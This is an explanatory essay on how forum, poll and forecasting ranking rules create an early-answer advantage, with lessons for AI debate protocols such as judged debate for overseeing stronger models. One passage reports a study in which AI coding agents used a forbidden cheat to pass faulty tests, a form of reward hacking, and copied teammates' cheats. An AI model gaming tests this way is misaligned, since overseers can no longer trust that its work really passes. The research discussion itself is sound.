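# Ranking systems that reward slow deliberation and their lessons for AI debate protocols

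## What forums, deliberative polls, forecasting platforms and AI debates do

Any system that collects contributions from many people must turn them into something a reader can use, such as an ordered page or an average. Simple designs tend to create an early-answer advantage, which is the extra votes or attention an answer gets because it arrived first, whatever its quality. On a forum, an early answer gathers votes for longer than a late one, and later contributors read it before they write their own. Designers of forums, polls and forecasting sites have tried many ways to give considered contributions a better chance, such as hiding votes for a while or polling people only after they have discussed an issue. AI researchers who make models argue with one another now face a similar problem. They must decide what each model reads, what earns it a reward and how to settle on a result.

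### Five systems

On a voting forum such as Reddit or Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers), members vote one another's posts up or down. Software combines the votes, sometimes with the post's age, to produce a ranked page. A post's position reflects how many of the people who happened to see it liked it, and nobody certifies that the top answer is right. Members vote while others are still writing.

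In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random, representative sample of a population, send the participants balanced briefing materials and invite them to spend a weekend together. Small groups discuss the issue with trained moderators and prepare questions, which they then put to competing experts and political leaders. Afterwards everyone answers the survey again. The poll produces two distributions of opinion, one from before the deliberation and one from after, and organisers read the second as an estimate of what the whole public would think if it had the chance to study the issue. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, ordinary polls capture only "surface impressions of sound bites and headlines".

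On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, the operator posts a question with a deadline and a checkable outcome. Forecasters enter a probability and revise it as news arrives, and the site publishes a pooled forecast. Once the outcome is known, the operator scores the forecasts, which creates a record of who was right. The score usually comes from a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

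In a group debate, several AI models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. This method, called multi-agent debate, goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each copy of a language model first solves the problem alone. It then receives the other copies' responses in its prompt and updates its own, and this step repeats. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds. The procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, but the copies almost always ended on a single answer. Prompts that made them less likely to change their answers led to longer debates. Designers need a stopping rule for debates that don't reach agreement. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found that most systems finish by majority vote, consensus or a judge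 model's choice, and that nearly all cap the number of rounds. The output is one answer, which designers hope is better than the one a single copy would have given.

Judged debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for questions that a human cannot evaluate unaided. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent is trained to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide the narrow point at the end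 of this line of argument, rather than compare everything about the two places.

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also offer an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who simply checks a proposed solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge watching a debate between perfect players can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP. Real debaters are not perfect players, and Irving and colleagues present the result only as a reason for hope.

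The word "debate" is used for two different designs, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from methods in which models discuss in turn and then vote. In its version, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model rules on whether the answer is correct. That ruling can then serve as a reward in training the stronger model. Irving and colleagues note that the agents can answer without debating once training is over. Group debate has to be run again for every question. The two designs are also tested against different baselines. Group debate has to beat a majority vote among models that answer independently, while judged debate has to leave the judge better informed than a single adviser arguing one side would.

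### Four meanings of "slow"

People who ask for slower deliberation may want any of four things: more time to pass before a contribution or its score becomes public, more thought behind each contribution, more rounds so that contributors can read and answer one another, or the same chance for somebody who arrives on the third day as for somebody who arrives in the first minute.

An experiment by Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, helps distinguish extra rounds of exchange from extra thought, late arrival and elapsed time. They put questions to 23 open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download), then told each model that several others had agreed on a different answer, and asked again. This added a round of exchange, but in most conditions the model had to answer immediately,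 using a single token (a word or fragment of a word) on multiple-choice questions, so the extra round brought no extra thought. In one condition the model read the same message but could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before answering, which allowed more thought without adding a round. Arriving late could not matter, since every model faced its own scripted peers. Waiting a week to publish the immediate answers would have added elapsed time but no deliberation.

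Forums have the same gap. If a site hides scores for some hours (a hidden period), voters see the tally later, but a member can still write an answer in thirty seconds.

### Incentives, exposure and selection

An incentive effect is a change in contributors' behavior caused by the reward they expect. Stack Overflow members earn reputation points when others vote up their answers, and their totals grow mainly with the number of questions they answer. A member who wants points therefore has a reason to write ten quick answers in the time one careful answer would take.

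An exposure effect is a change in a contributor's judgement caused by seeing others' answers or votes first. Muchnik et al., in *Social Influence Bias*, measured one on a social news site by adding false first votes to randomly chosen comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months (UPI, 2013). A false up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, while users tended to correct a false down-vote. Because the false votes were assigned at random, the difference must come from what readers saw and not from comment quality.

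A selection effect is a change in the final result caused by how contributions are ranked, filtered or combined. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, lets its communities choose whether the asker's accepted answer stays pinned at the top of the page. Changing that setting can alter which answer a visitor reads first, even if no answer or vote has changed. One rule often produces several effects, since people also read whatever is at the top before they vote.

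The distinction matters for AI because the three effects depend on different things. Many people want reputation without being told to. A language model pursues points only if its training rewarded it for doing so or if an instruction gets it to, and instructions don't work reliably. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on performance. Some tasks were too easy to allow any improvement, but the models got only about a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles right, so they could have improved there. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a partial exception in five older models. Promising $1,000 for a task made a model more likely to choose it but didn't consistently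 improve the work.

Telling models that errors will be penalized has also had little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could decline to answer and that the penalty for a wrong answer was up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models almost never declined. Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a small model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for an error. Answering therefore had a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded λ/(1+λ), or one half when λ is 1. On logic puzzles, wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%, but the model declined to answer many more of the hard puzzles.

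Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the effect of a stated confidence threshold separately from the wording around it. Moon told small open models to answer only above a stated probability of being correct. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon also notes that four frontier models in earlier work partly followed the stated rule. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but at high thresholds they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

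When Hussain and Nielbo's models were told that their peers unanimously backed a wrong answer, they abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models were not offered any reward for agreeing.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested both routes, stating what earns acceptance and showing agents a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only a forbidden cheat could pass. Of 68 agents working alone who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read this. The bare statement thus had a large effect. Exposure had a larger one, as 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat broke the rule, against 4% of those who saw only honest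 work. An accepted cheat also shows what earns acceptance, so the 94% mixes the two effects. But 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat when the "accepted" labels were removed, compared with 81 when the labels were there. Models also differ a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Forum designs differ in what they require when applied to AI models. Hiding other contributors' answers can change a model's behaviour immediately. A points scheme requires a training run, or at least evidence that the particular model responds to stated points. Ranking and vote-counting rules require neither, because they act on answers that already exist.

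### What counts as an improvement

Accuracy against a known answer is the only common measure that tests truth directly. Mathematics benchmarks include the answers, and forecasting questions have them once the event happens, but a question about what a country ought to do may never have one. Researchers then measure effort, opinion change, agreement or participant satisfaction instead, and each of these can rise while accuracy falls.

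Effort is hard to observe. Nahum and colleagues estimated it from the length of a response and another model's rating of the effort visible in it, but an answer can do well on both and still be wrong.

Measuring deliberation by how many opinions change counts corrections and new mistakes alike. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, separated the two by showing four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They fixed 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were divided and 51.5% when the peers were unanimously right. The smaller rise in corrections may partly reflect difficulty, since the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

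Agreement has the same weakness. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, when models abandoned an MMLU answer, they switched to the option their peers had named about 84% of the time, so they moved towards consensus as they became less accurate. Satisfaction measures whether participants found a process fair or worth their time, which matters a good deal for getting people to accept its outcome, but participants can enjoy a discussion and still reach the wrong conclusion. Deliberative polls usually have no answer key for their central policy questions, so the claim that people's views improved rather than just changed needs an argument about the quality of the information and discussion behind them.

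## Early answers, visible votes and hidden scores on forums

Changing the ranking formula can correct for the extra time early answers have to collect votes. It can't stop voters from copying one another, so some forums also hide scores for a while.

### What the ranking formulas reward

The simplest rule sorts answers by up-votes minus down-votes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) describes this as the site's default at the time. Under this rule, an answer with a week's worth of votes competes against one that has been up for an hour.

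Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, makes an item's score fall with age. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives the formula for stories:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has the larger exponent, so every story eventually sinks. A one-hour-old story with 11 votes ties with a ten-hour-old story that has about 227. "Controversial" stories also receive a severe penalty once they reach 40 comments, which pushes fast-growing arguments down the page. The site also ranks comments within a thread by age and points, which helps late comments compete with older ones. But the same decay takes the whole thread off the front page, so someone who spends two days on a reply may post it after most readers have left.

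Reddit's "hot" order for posts adds a term for votes to a term for posting time. For a post with more up-votes than down-votes:

hot = log₁₀(up-votes − down-votes) + posting time in seconds / 45,000

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net votes to stay level with one posted 12.5 hours later. Documentation by mitodl, an MIT software team that ran its own version of Reddit's code, describes the rule this way. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 net vote to 10 lifts a post as far as going from 10 to 100. A post's first votes therefore count most, which favors posts that win approval quickly.

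For comments, Reddit introduced an order called "best" in 2009. It uses a method from Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, who first devised it for a joke website. The problem is that a comment with a single up-vote has 100% approval, which is very little evidence. Miller's method treats the votes as a sample, works out the range of true approval rates that could plausibly have produced them, and ranks comments by the bottom of that range. Statisticians call this figure the Wilson lower bound:

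lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of up-votes, n is the number of votes and z sets the degree of caution. Miller uses z = 1.96, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. A version of Reddit's code in *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) uses z = 1.28, which corresponds to an 80% interval and penalizes comments with few votes less heavily.

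| Comment | Net score | Lower bound, z = 1.96 | Lower bound, z = 1.28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early: 40 up, 10 down | 30 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Late: 5 up, 0 down | 5 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Late: 10 up, 0 down | 10 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Under net score, the late comment would need 31 up-votes and no down-votes to overtake the early one. Under the Wilson rule, it would need eight at z = 1.96 and five at z = 1.28. LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, copied the rule because it reduces the disadvantage of late comments. Its announcement, *New “Best” comment sorting system*, explains that sorting by net score favours early comments because readers see them first.

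But the late comment still has to find eight voters. If one in twenty readers votes on it, it needs 160 readers, and a comment at the bottom of a long thread may never get them. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) criticizes this feedback loop, in which high-ranked comments get more readers and therefore more votes, which keep them ranked high. The criticism is right, but the essay also puts the number of votes a new comment needs at about 25, and the formula contains no such threshold. At z = 1.96, the score of a comment with steady 85% approval rises gradually, from 0.66 after 25 votes to 0.77 after 100.

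The Wilson rule also assumes that each vote is an independent judgement. If some of the 40 people who approved of the early comment did so because others already had, the votes contain less evidence than the same number of independent votes would, and the comment's lower bound is too high.

Hacker News still uses age decay. A January 2026 copy of its FAQ describes dividing points by a power of age but doesn't give the exponents. It also lists user flags, moderators' actions and software that demotes "overheated discussions" as influences on rank. It's harder to tell what Reddit does now. Social Media Today reports that Reddit moved the "best" order of its mobile home feed, which ranks posts rather than comments, to machine learning. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, describe the inner workings of trending feeds, including Reddit's, as opaque. The published code is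 therefore weak evidence of how Reddit ranks things today, though it is good evidence of how it once did.

### The early-answer advantage on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's members call the race to answer first the "fastest gun in the West" problem. In *How big is the Fastest Gun in the West bias?*, Ericson (2014) measured the first answer's advantage by subtracting the second answer's score from the first's. The comparison covered only questions with exactly two answers, neither with a negative score. When the answers were one to five minutes apart, the first scored 0.43 points higher on average, which is worth a little over four reputation points per question.

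The advantage appeared at gaps of under a minute, peaked at about two minutes and had nearly disappeared by half an hour. Yet the average over all gaps, including answers years apart, was 0.47. These findings are hard to reconcile, because an advantage that vanished after half an hour should pull the overall average down. Ericson warns that the data for long gaps are very noisy, and takes the 0.47 to mean that being later is not much worse than being second. On questions with a thousand views or fewer, the difference was 0.35, which a better answer could overcome.

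The comparison has two weaknesses, and both probably make the advantage look bigger than it is. Ericson points out that the fastest answerers may also be the best programmers, in which case some of the 0.43 is a fair reward for quality. The comparison also leaves out answers with negative scores. A hasty answerer who misreads the question can collect down-votes and have the answer deleted, so the first answers that remain in the data were both fast and acceptable.

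Ericson also defends speed. A programmer who is stuck gains something from getting an answer a few minutes sooner, because switching to another task and back has a cost. A ranking rule that removed every benefit of being early would remove this one as well. (How a rule for paying contributors makes them rush or wait is a separate question, with its own theory.)

### Random votes and random positions

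Muchnik's experiment with false first votes separated the effect of an early lead from that of quality. According to MIT News, a false up-vote made the next person to view a comment 32% more likely to rate it positively. It also raised the average rating by 25% and made a comment 30% more likely to end with a very high rating. Comments with a false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but corrective up-votes outnumbered them.

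Muchnik et al. attribute the upward drift to a mixture of changed opinions and higher turnout, combined with users' general tendency to vote up. This matters for design because higher turnout alone would provide more information about the comment. Changed opinions provide less, because voters are then partly repeating what they saw.

Positive herding also depended on the subject, appearing in comments on politics, business, and culture and society but not in those on IT, economics, general news or "fun". The 25% figure is therefore weak evidence about a programming site such as Stack Overflow. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence and was not part of the team, asked whether the positive bias was specific to the site, which the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

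That site ordered comments by time alone, so a false vote changed the number beside a comment but not its position. On Reddit a vote changes both. Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015), in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, cast random votes on Reddit posts and found that an up-vote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A random down-vote lowered the final score by 5.15%, so Reddit's users did not fully correct it. A likely reason is that a down-vote also moves the post to where fewer people can see it and correct its score. But the experiments differed in other ways too. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which reports experiments on 93,019 Reddit posts and 128,316 comments, notes that Muchnik's site had friendships between users and that Muchnik's team always voted the moment a comment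 appeared. The Reddit experimenters delayed their votes by random intervals.

Chan and colleagues tested the effect of a post's position separately from that of its vote and comment counts. They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's trending page, each with ten posts, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read. They rotated the same posts through all ten positions and hid the vote and comment counts from some participants. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Showing or hiding the counts made no significant difference. Only 4.6% of participants said that position had influenced them.

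People also rated a post's quality, relevance and trustworthiness about the same wherever it appeared, though its position affected whether they chose to look at it. That fits the feedback loop in Reddit's comment order, where late comments do badly more because few people read them than because readers dislike them.

Visible scores can still matter. All ten posts had already reached the trending page, so their counts were probably all impressive, and participants were choosing what to read, not voting. Muchnik's team measured votes and found that a single visible vote could shift later votes. There is weaker evidence that a first comment's tone has a similar influence. *LW anchoring experiment* describes an informal LessWrong test of whether a positive or negative first comment shifts an article's score. The test found a medium-to-large difference, but the data did not fit the statistical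 assumptions, and the write-up includes the caveat that there may be no effect.

### Hiding comment scores on Reddit

In 2013 Reddit began letting the moderators of each subreddit (a community with its own topic and rules) hide a comment's score for between one minute and one day after it appears. The setting hides only the number. Members can still vote, the software can still sort comments by score, and the votes still count towards each author's public reputation. A reader who sorts by "top" can therefore see which comments are ahead, though not by how much.

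Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, studied what correlates with hiding comment scores in 226 subreddits about software development and data science between November 2018 and April 2019. They expected that more people would join in when scores were hidden, because a newcomer's comment would not look like a failure beside a popular one. They also expected that discussions would run deeper, because early comments would draw less of the attention, and that fewer people would make a large effort, because public approval is part of the reward for it.

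Only 34 of the 226 subreddits hid scores, for a median of one hour and a mean of 4.6 hours. Busier communities tended to choose shorter periods. About 48% of comments arrived within an hour of the post and 88% within a day. Reddit doesn't release the times of votes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much voting took place while scores were hidden.

Tausczik and Cupani matched each of the 34 subreddits with one that showed its scores and was similar in topic, size, age, moderation, and rules on images and tags. They then analysed 394,898 posts across the 68 communities.

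| Measure | Scores visible | Scores hidden | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% | Yes |
| Replies per post | 4.2 | 4.5 | No |
| Average reply length, in characters | 196 | 209 | No |
| Replies with links, per post | 0.92 | 1.07 | Yes, narrowly |
| Poor replies, per post | 0.10 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Blocks of code, per post | 0.24 | 0.14 | Yes |

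(All rows except the top one cover only posts that got a reply.)

Communities with hidden scores left fewer posts unanswered than those with visible scores. They also had more replies with links, which Tausczik and Cupani count as a sign of quality, and more poor replies. They had about 40% fewer blocks of code, which take work to write. One would expect this pattern if a visible score both discourages people from joining in and rewards effort. The differences were small by the researchers' own standard.

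The increase in links is the least secure of these results. Tausczik and Cupani ran 13 tests without adjusting for the number of tests, and say that three of the four significant differences in their summary would still be significant after an adjustment. The link result, with a p-value of 0.03, is the one that would not. Without it, the study still shows that hidden scores go with more answered posts, more poor replies and less code, but not with more good replies.

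Part of the rise in the figure for poor replies, from 0.10 to 0.16, could also reflect a change in voting rather than in what people wrote. Tausczik and Cupani counted a reply as poor if moderators had deleted it or if its score was zero or below. Muchnik's experiment suggests that readers who see an unfair negative score tend to correct it. If the score is hidden, they can't see that it needs correcting, so some decent replies may stay at zero.

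There was almost no sign that hiding scores led to deeper discussion. Words of agreement were about as common with hidden scores as with visible ones, and so were words of disagreement. Most measures of who replied to whom were also similar. The share of members with no connection to anyone else was 6% with hidden scores and 8% with visible ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this is a weak test. Most of these communities hid scores for only a few hours at most, and the order of comments could still show which ones were leading. The measures of who replied to whom also used only 136 observations, two for each community. The study doesn't show what would happen if a forum hid both scores and order for a day.

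The larger difficulty is that moderators chose the setting. Before matching, the subreddits with hidden scores had 7.65 moderators on average, compared with 3.74 for the rest. They were also less likely to allow images and more likely to let members tag their posts. Matching compares communities that look alike on everything the researchers measured, so it can address differences like these but not unmeasured ones. Suppose that moderators tend to hide scores in communities full of beginners' questions. Such communities might answer more posts and contain less code whatever the setting, and the researchers would attribute the difference to hidden scores. If Reddit had assigned the setting at random, both groups would have included roughly equal numbers of beginners' communities, and other unmeasured differences would have been balanced too. Tausczik and Cupani accept that they cannot draw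 definitive causal conclusions.

### Random order and a minimum of attention

Besides hiding scores, Reddit's "contest mode" shuffles the comments and collapses the replies, according to *Contest Mode*, a request for a similar feature in the forum software Discourse. Readers therefore can't tell which comments are leading from either the scores or the order. The request proposed shuffling topics during a time-limited event, such as a call for product ideas, and sorting them by votes again afterwards.

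There is little evidence that contest mode improves discussion. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* reports that discussion improved when r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people ask strangers to judge their conduct, tried it on all new posts, but the essay gives no figures. A clearer drawback is that random order gives an excellent comment no more readers than a useless one. If a thread has 200 comments and each reader looks at ten, each comment reaches one reader in twenty. Shuffling makes sense while votes are coming in, but much less sense for people who arrive later to read the result.

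A compromise is to give new comments some attention and then rank them by their votes. The same essay recommends Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the use of existing knowledge against the need to learn more. For every page view, the software randomly draws an approval rate for each comment from the range that is plausible given its votes, then sorts by the draws. A new comment sometimes lands near the top because its range is wide, while one with hundreds of votes hardly moves because its range is narrow. If the software starts by treating every approval rate as equally likely, a comment with no votes would appear above the comment with 40 up and 10 down on about 21% of page views. Under Reddit's "best", the comment with no votes would score zero. Nobody appears to have tested Thompson sampling on Reddit's comments.

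Lemmy (2019), an open-source alternative to Reddit, gets a similar result from a formula that divides the logarithm of the score by a power of age:

rank = scale factor × log(max(1, 3 + score)) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Under Lemmy's ranking formula, a new comment with a score of 1 would start above a ten-hour-old comment with a score of 30. If neither got another vote, it would stay there for about 13 hours, long enough for a fair number of people to read it. According to Lemmy's documentation, the formula "negates the inherent advantage of early comments", but this describes what the designers intended and no experiment supports it. The formula could also overcorrect and favor whoever posts last.

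Social Protocols, a group that runs an alternative front page for Hacker News stories, points out that the same story can receive vastly different numbers of votes each time someone submits it, depending on a few early votes. The group asked Hacker News to run official ranking experiments.

### Editors' picks

A forum can also have editors choose which comments to highlight. At *The New York Times*, moderators read comments before publication and give a "Times Pick" badge to those they find most interesting or thoughtful. The badge can have a selection effect by directing readers to particular comments, and it may also have an incentive effect on the people who receive it.

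In *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, Wang and Diakopoulos (2021) looked for the incentive effect in 13.2 million comments from 2007 to 2015, of which 2.5% were Picks. They trained a model to estimate each comment's probability of becoming a Pick and used that probability as a quality score, which had a correlation of 0.58 with ratings by paid readers. They then compared people who received their first Pick with people who had written a comment of equal estimated quality but never received a Pick.

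The median quality of a person's next comment rose from 0.353 to 0.363 after a first Pick. A comment written just after the Pick outscored one written just before it about 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gain disappeared by the sixth comment. Quality fell slightly in the comparison group, so the Pick may have delayed a decline as much as it produced an improvement. A second Pick brought no clear gain. People who received a Pick within their first two comments also commented again sooner.

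These gains are tiny, but the *Times* did not email people when it picked their comments, so some recipients may never have known. Editors chose the recipients, and the matching relied on a single score that cannot capture everything an editor notices. The score measures how closely a comment resembles what *Times* editors like, and it depends partly on how many replies and recommendations the comment received, which reflect its readers as well as its author. Wang and Diakopoulos describe their results as correlations and call for controlled experiments.

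They found that the badge influenced bystanders even less. Replies to Picks were slightly better than replies to other comments, but almost all of the difference was associated with the quality of the comment being answered, so good comments seem to draw good replies whether or not they have a badge. The badge itself added 0.0016 to the predicted score.

Editors and readers favour different comments. Böwing and Gildersleve (2024), in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, cite earlier research in which only 17.2% of *New York Times* comments made both groups' lists. Readers preferred direct, confrontational comments that matched their own views, while editors chose more articulate and conciliatory ones. Their own study covers 1.2 million comments at the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, where editors pin selected comments to the top of the page. Those editors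 favoured complex comments, but also timely ones. Letting editors choose may therefore preserve part of the early-answer advantage, unless they go back to old threads.

Pinning works because few people change a page's default order. Böwing and Gildersleve simulated 66 ways of ordering the same comments, with and without pins, and found large differences in the sentiment, readability and relevance of the comments that came first. These differences came entirely from the ordering.

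### Separate votes for quality and agreement

An up-vote can mean "this is well argued" or "I agree". Readers can register agreement in a second, but checking an argument takes longer, so a short comment that states a popular view can outrank a careful one that reaches an unpopular conclusion. In 2022 LessWrong began letting readers vote separately on a comment's overall value and on whether they agree with it. Only votes on overall value affect the comment's position and its author's reputation.

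A reader who finds a comment careful but mistaken can now vote it up and separately mark disagreement. That should make it less risky to write such a comment, because disagreement no longer reduces the author's reputation or readership. But people may not use the votes this way. Someone who dislikes a conclusion can still mark the comment down on both scales, and because both totals are visible, later voters can follow earlier ones on each. No published experiment appears to have compared the same forum with one vote and with two, so the case for the design rests on reasoning about incentives and on LessWrong's decision to keep it.

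## When a reward rule makes contributors rush or wait

Forum data can show that early answers do better, but not what people would do if the site awarded points differently. Game theorists have worked this out for some simple cases, and they find that the same rule can make people hurry on one question and wait on another, depending on how the pieces of information fit together.

### The question-and-answer game

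*Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums* (Jain, Chen and Parkes, 2014) models a site like Yahoo! Answers, where the asker chose one best answer and its author received the points. Each user holds one piece of information and picks one of a fixed number of rounds in which to post. A user who posts alone adds her piece to everything already on the page, so the newest answer is always the best. If several users post in the same round, the asker combines their pieces and those users tie.

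The asker closes the question in the first round in which the answer's value reaches a threshold that only the asker knows. In the model, this threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the value of all the pieces combined, so the chance that a round closes the question equals the share of the total value added in that round. A user who waits can build on more of the other answers, but the question may close before they post.

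Pieces of information are substitutes if each additional piece adds less value than the one before, and complements if each adds more. Two restaurants near Times Square are substitutes for someone who wants one lunch, while a walk along Boston's Freedom Trail and lunch at a market on the trail are complements because together they make a day out.

Jain and colleagues compare three ways of awarding points:

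- **Best answer:** one point goes to the best answer, with ties broken at random. Since later answers include earlier ones, the winner is always somebody who posted in the final round before closing.
- **Approval voting:** a fixed number of the most recent answers, at least two but not all of them, earn a point each. Naver Knowledge-iN, a large South Korean site, lets askers choose more than one best answer.
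- **Proportional share:** the asker divides one point among the rounds according to the value each added, and users who posted in the same round split its share equally.

Suppose there are three users and two rounds, and each user holds one piece of the answer. The pieces are complements, with the first one posted adding 1 to the answer's value, the second adding 2 and the third adding 3, for a total of 6. If everyone posts in round one, the question is certain to close and each user expects 1/3 of the point. If one user waits, the other two bring the value to 3, which closes the question half the time. The rest of the time, she posts the complete answer in round two and takes the whole point under the best-answer rule. She therefore expects 1/2 of the point from waiting, which is more than the 1/3 she expects from posting in round one.

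Under proportional share, she still gets to post only half the time, and then earns half the point because her piece supplies 3 of the 6 units of value. Waiting therefore earns her 1/4 of a point on average, so she does better to post at once. If the pieces are substitutes worth 3, 2 and 1, the first two bring the value to 5 out of 6. A user who waits under the best-answer rule then gets a turn only one time in six, so her expected reward is 1/6 of a point.

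The table gives the expected points for all three rules, with two points available under approval voting.

| Pieces and rule | All post in the same round | One user waits while the others post | One user posts while the others wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements, best answer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Complements, approval voting | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Complements, proportional share | 1/3 | 1/4 | 11/36 |
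| Substitutes, best answer | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Substitutes, approval voting | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Substitutes, proportional share | 1/3 | 1/36 | 3/4 |

Jain and colleagues prove in general that the best-answer rule has only one equilibrium (a pattern in which no user gains by changing only their own behavior). Every user posts in the last round with complements and in the first round with substitutes. The race to answer first on Stack Overflow looks like the substitutes case, although rewards there depend on votes.

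The other two rules help with complements, but they don't guarantee a quick answer. Under proportional share, a user who goes first while the others wait expects 11/36, slightly less than the 1/3 she gets by waiting with them, so a group that is already waiting can keep waiting. Approval voting has the same weakness, and it can also cause waiting with substitutes. With the substitutes in the table, going first alone is worth 1/2 and waiting with the group is worth 2/3, so everyone waiting becomes an equilibrium, whereas the best-answer rule would have produced immediate replies. Proportional share avoids the problem with substitutes, but it needs an asker who can judge how much each answer added.

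### Why no rule works for every question

A perfect rule would make immediate posting the only equilibrium, whatever the pieces are worth. Jain and colleagues prove that no rule can do this and meet three conditions. Under anonymity, payments depend on when users post, not who they are. Under time-invariance, delaying every post by the same number of rounds doesn't change the payments. Value monotonicity means, roughly, that a more valuable contribution never earns less than a less valuable one and sometimes earns more.

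In the proof, a group of users is waiting to post in some later round. If their pieces of information are strong enough complements, a user who posts early is unlikely to close the question. If she doesn't, value monotonicity gives her less than an equal share of the reward because her contribution was the least valuable, so she does better to wait with the others.

Dropping one of the conditions avoids the problem. A site could reward only those who post in round one, which breaks time-invariance, or give the same reward to everyone who posts before the question closes, which breaks value monotonicity. Under either rule, each user's best choice is to post immediately, whatever the others do. Equal rewards do no harm in the model because every user has something real to contribute, but on an actual forum they would also go to people who posted without anything useful to say.

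### The same pattern in prediction markets

In the standard theoretical prediction market, traders take turns changing a published probability. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced, usually under a logarithmic scoring rule. Traders therefore make money if they move the probability towards the truth and lose money if they move it away. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus score people differently.

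Whether traders prefer to go first or second can depend on what information each one has. Suppose the question is whether two coins both landed heads, and each of two traders has seen one coin. If both trade honestly and the score uses logarithms to base 2, the first gains 0.31 on average and the second gains 0.50, so each would rather go second. Now suppose the question is how a single coin landed, and each trader has a separate reading of it that is right 80% of the time. Each would rather go first, because the first gains 0.28 on average and the second only 0.18, since the second reading often confirms the first.

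Chen and Waggoner (2017) generalize this in *Informational Substitutes*. If traders' information consists of strong substitutes, they reveal it as soon as they can in every equilibrium. If it consists of strong complements, they hold it back as long as they can. "Strong" means that the value of even partial or blurred versions of each piece falls or rises as other information comes out, which matters because traders can reveal only part of what they know. The converses hold too. For instance, if the information is not strongly substitutable, there is some order of trading in which no equilibrium has traders reveal everything as soon as they can.

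Chen and Waggoner give the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is less useful once the person has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together and neither is very informative alone. They also ask whether a market operator could always choose a scoring rule that turns the traders' information into substitutes, and their answer is largely negative, much like the impossibility result for forums.

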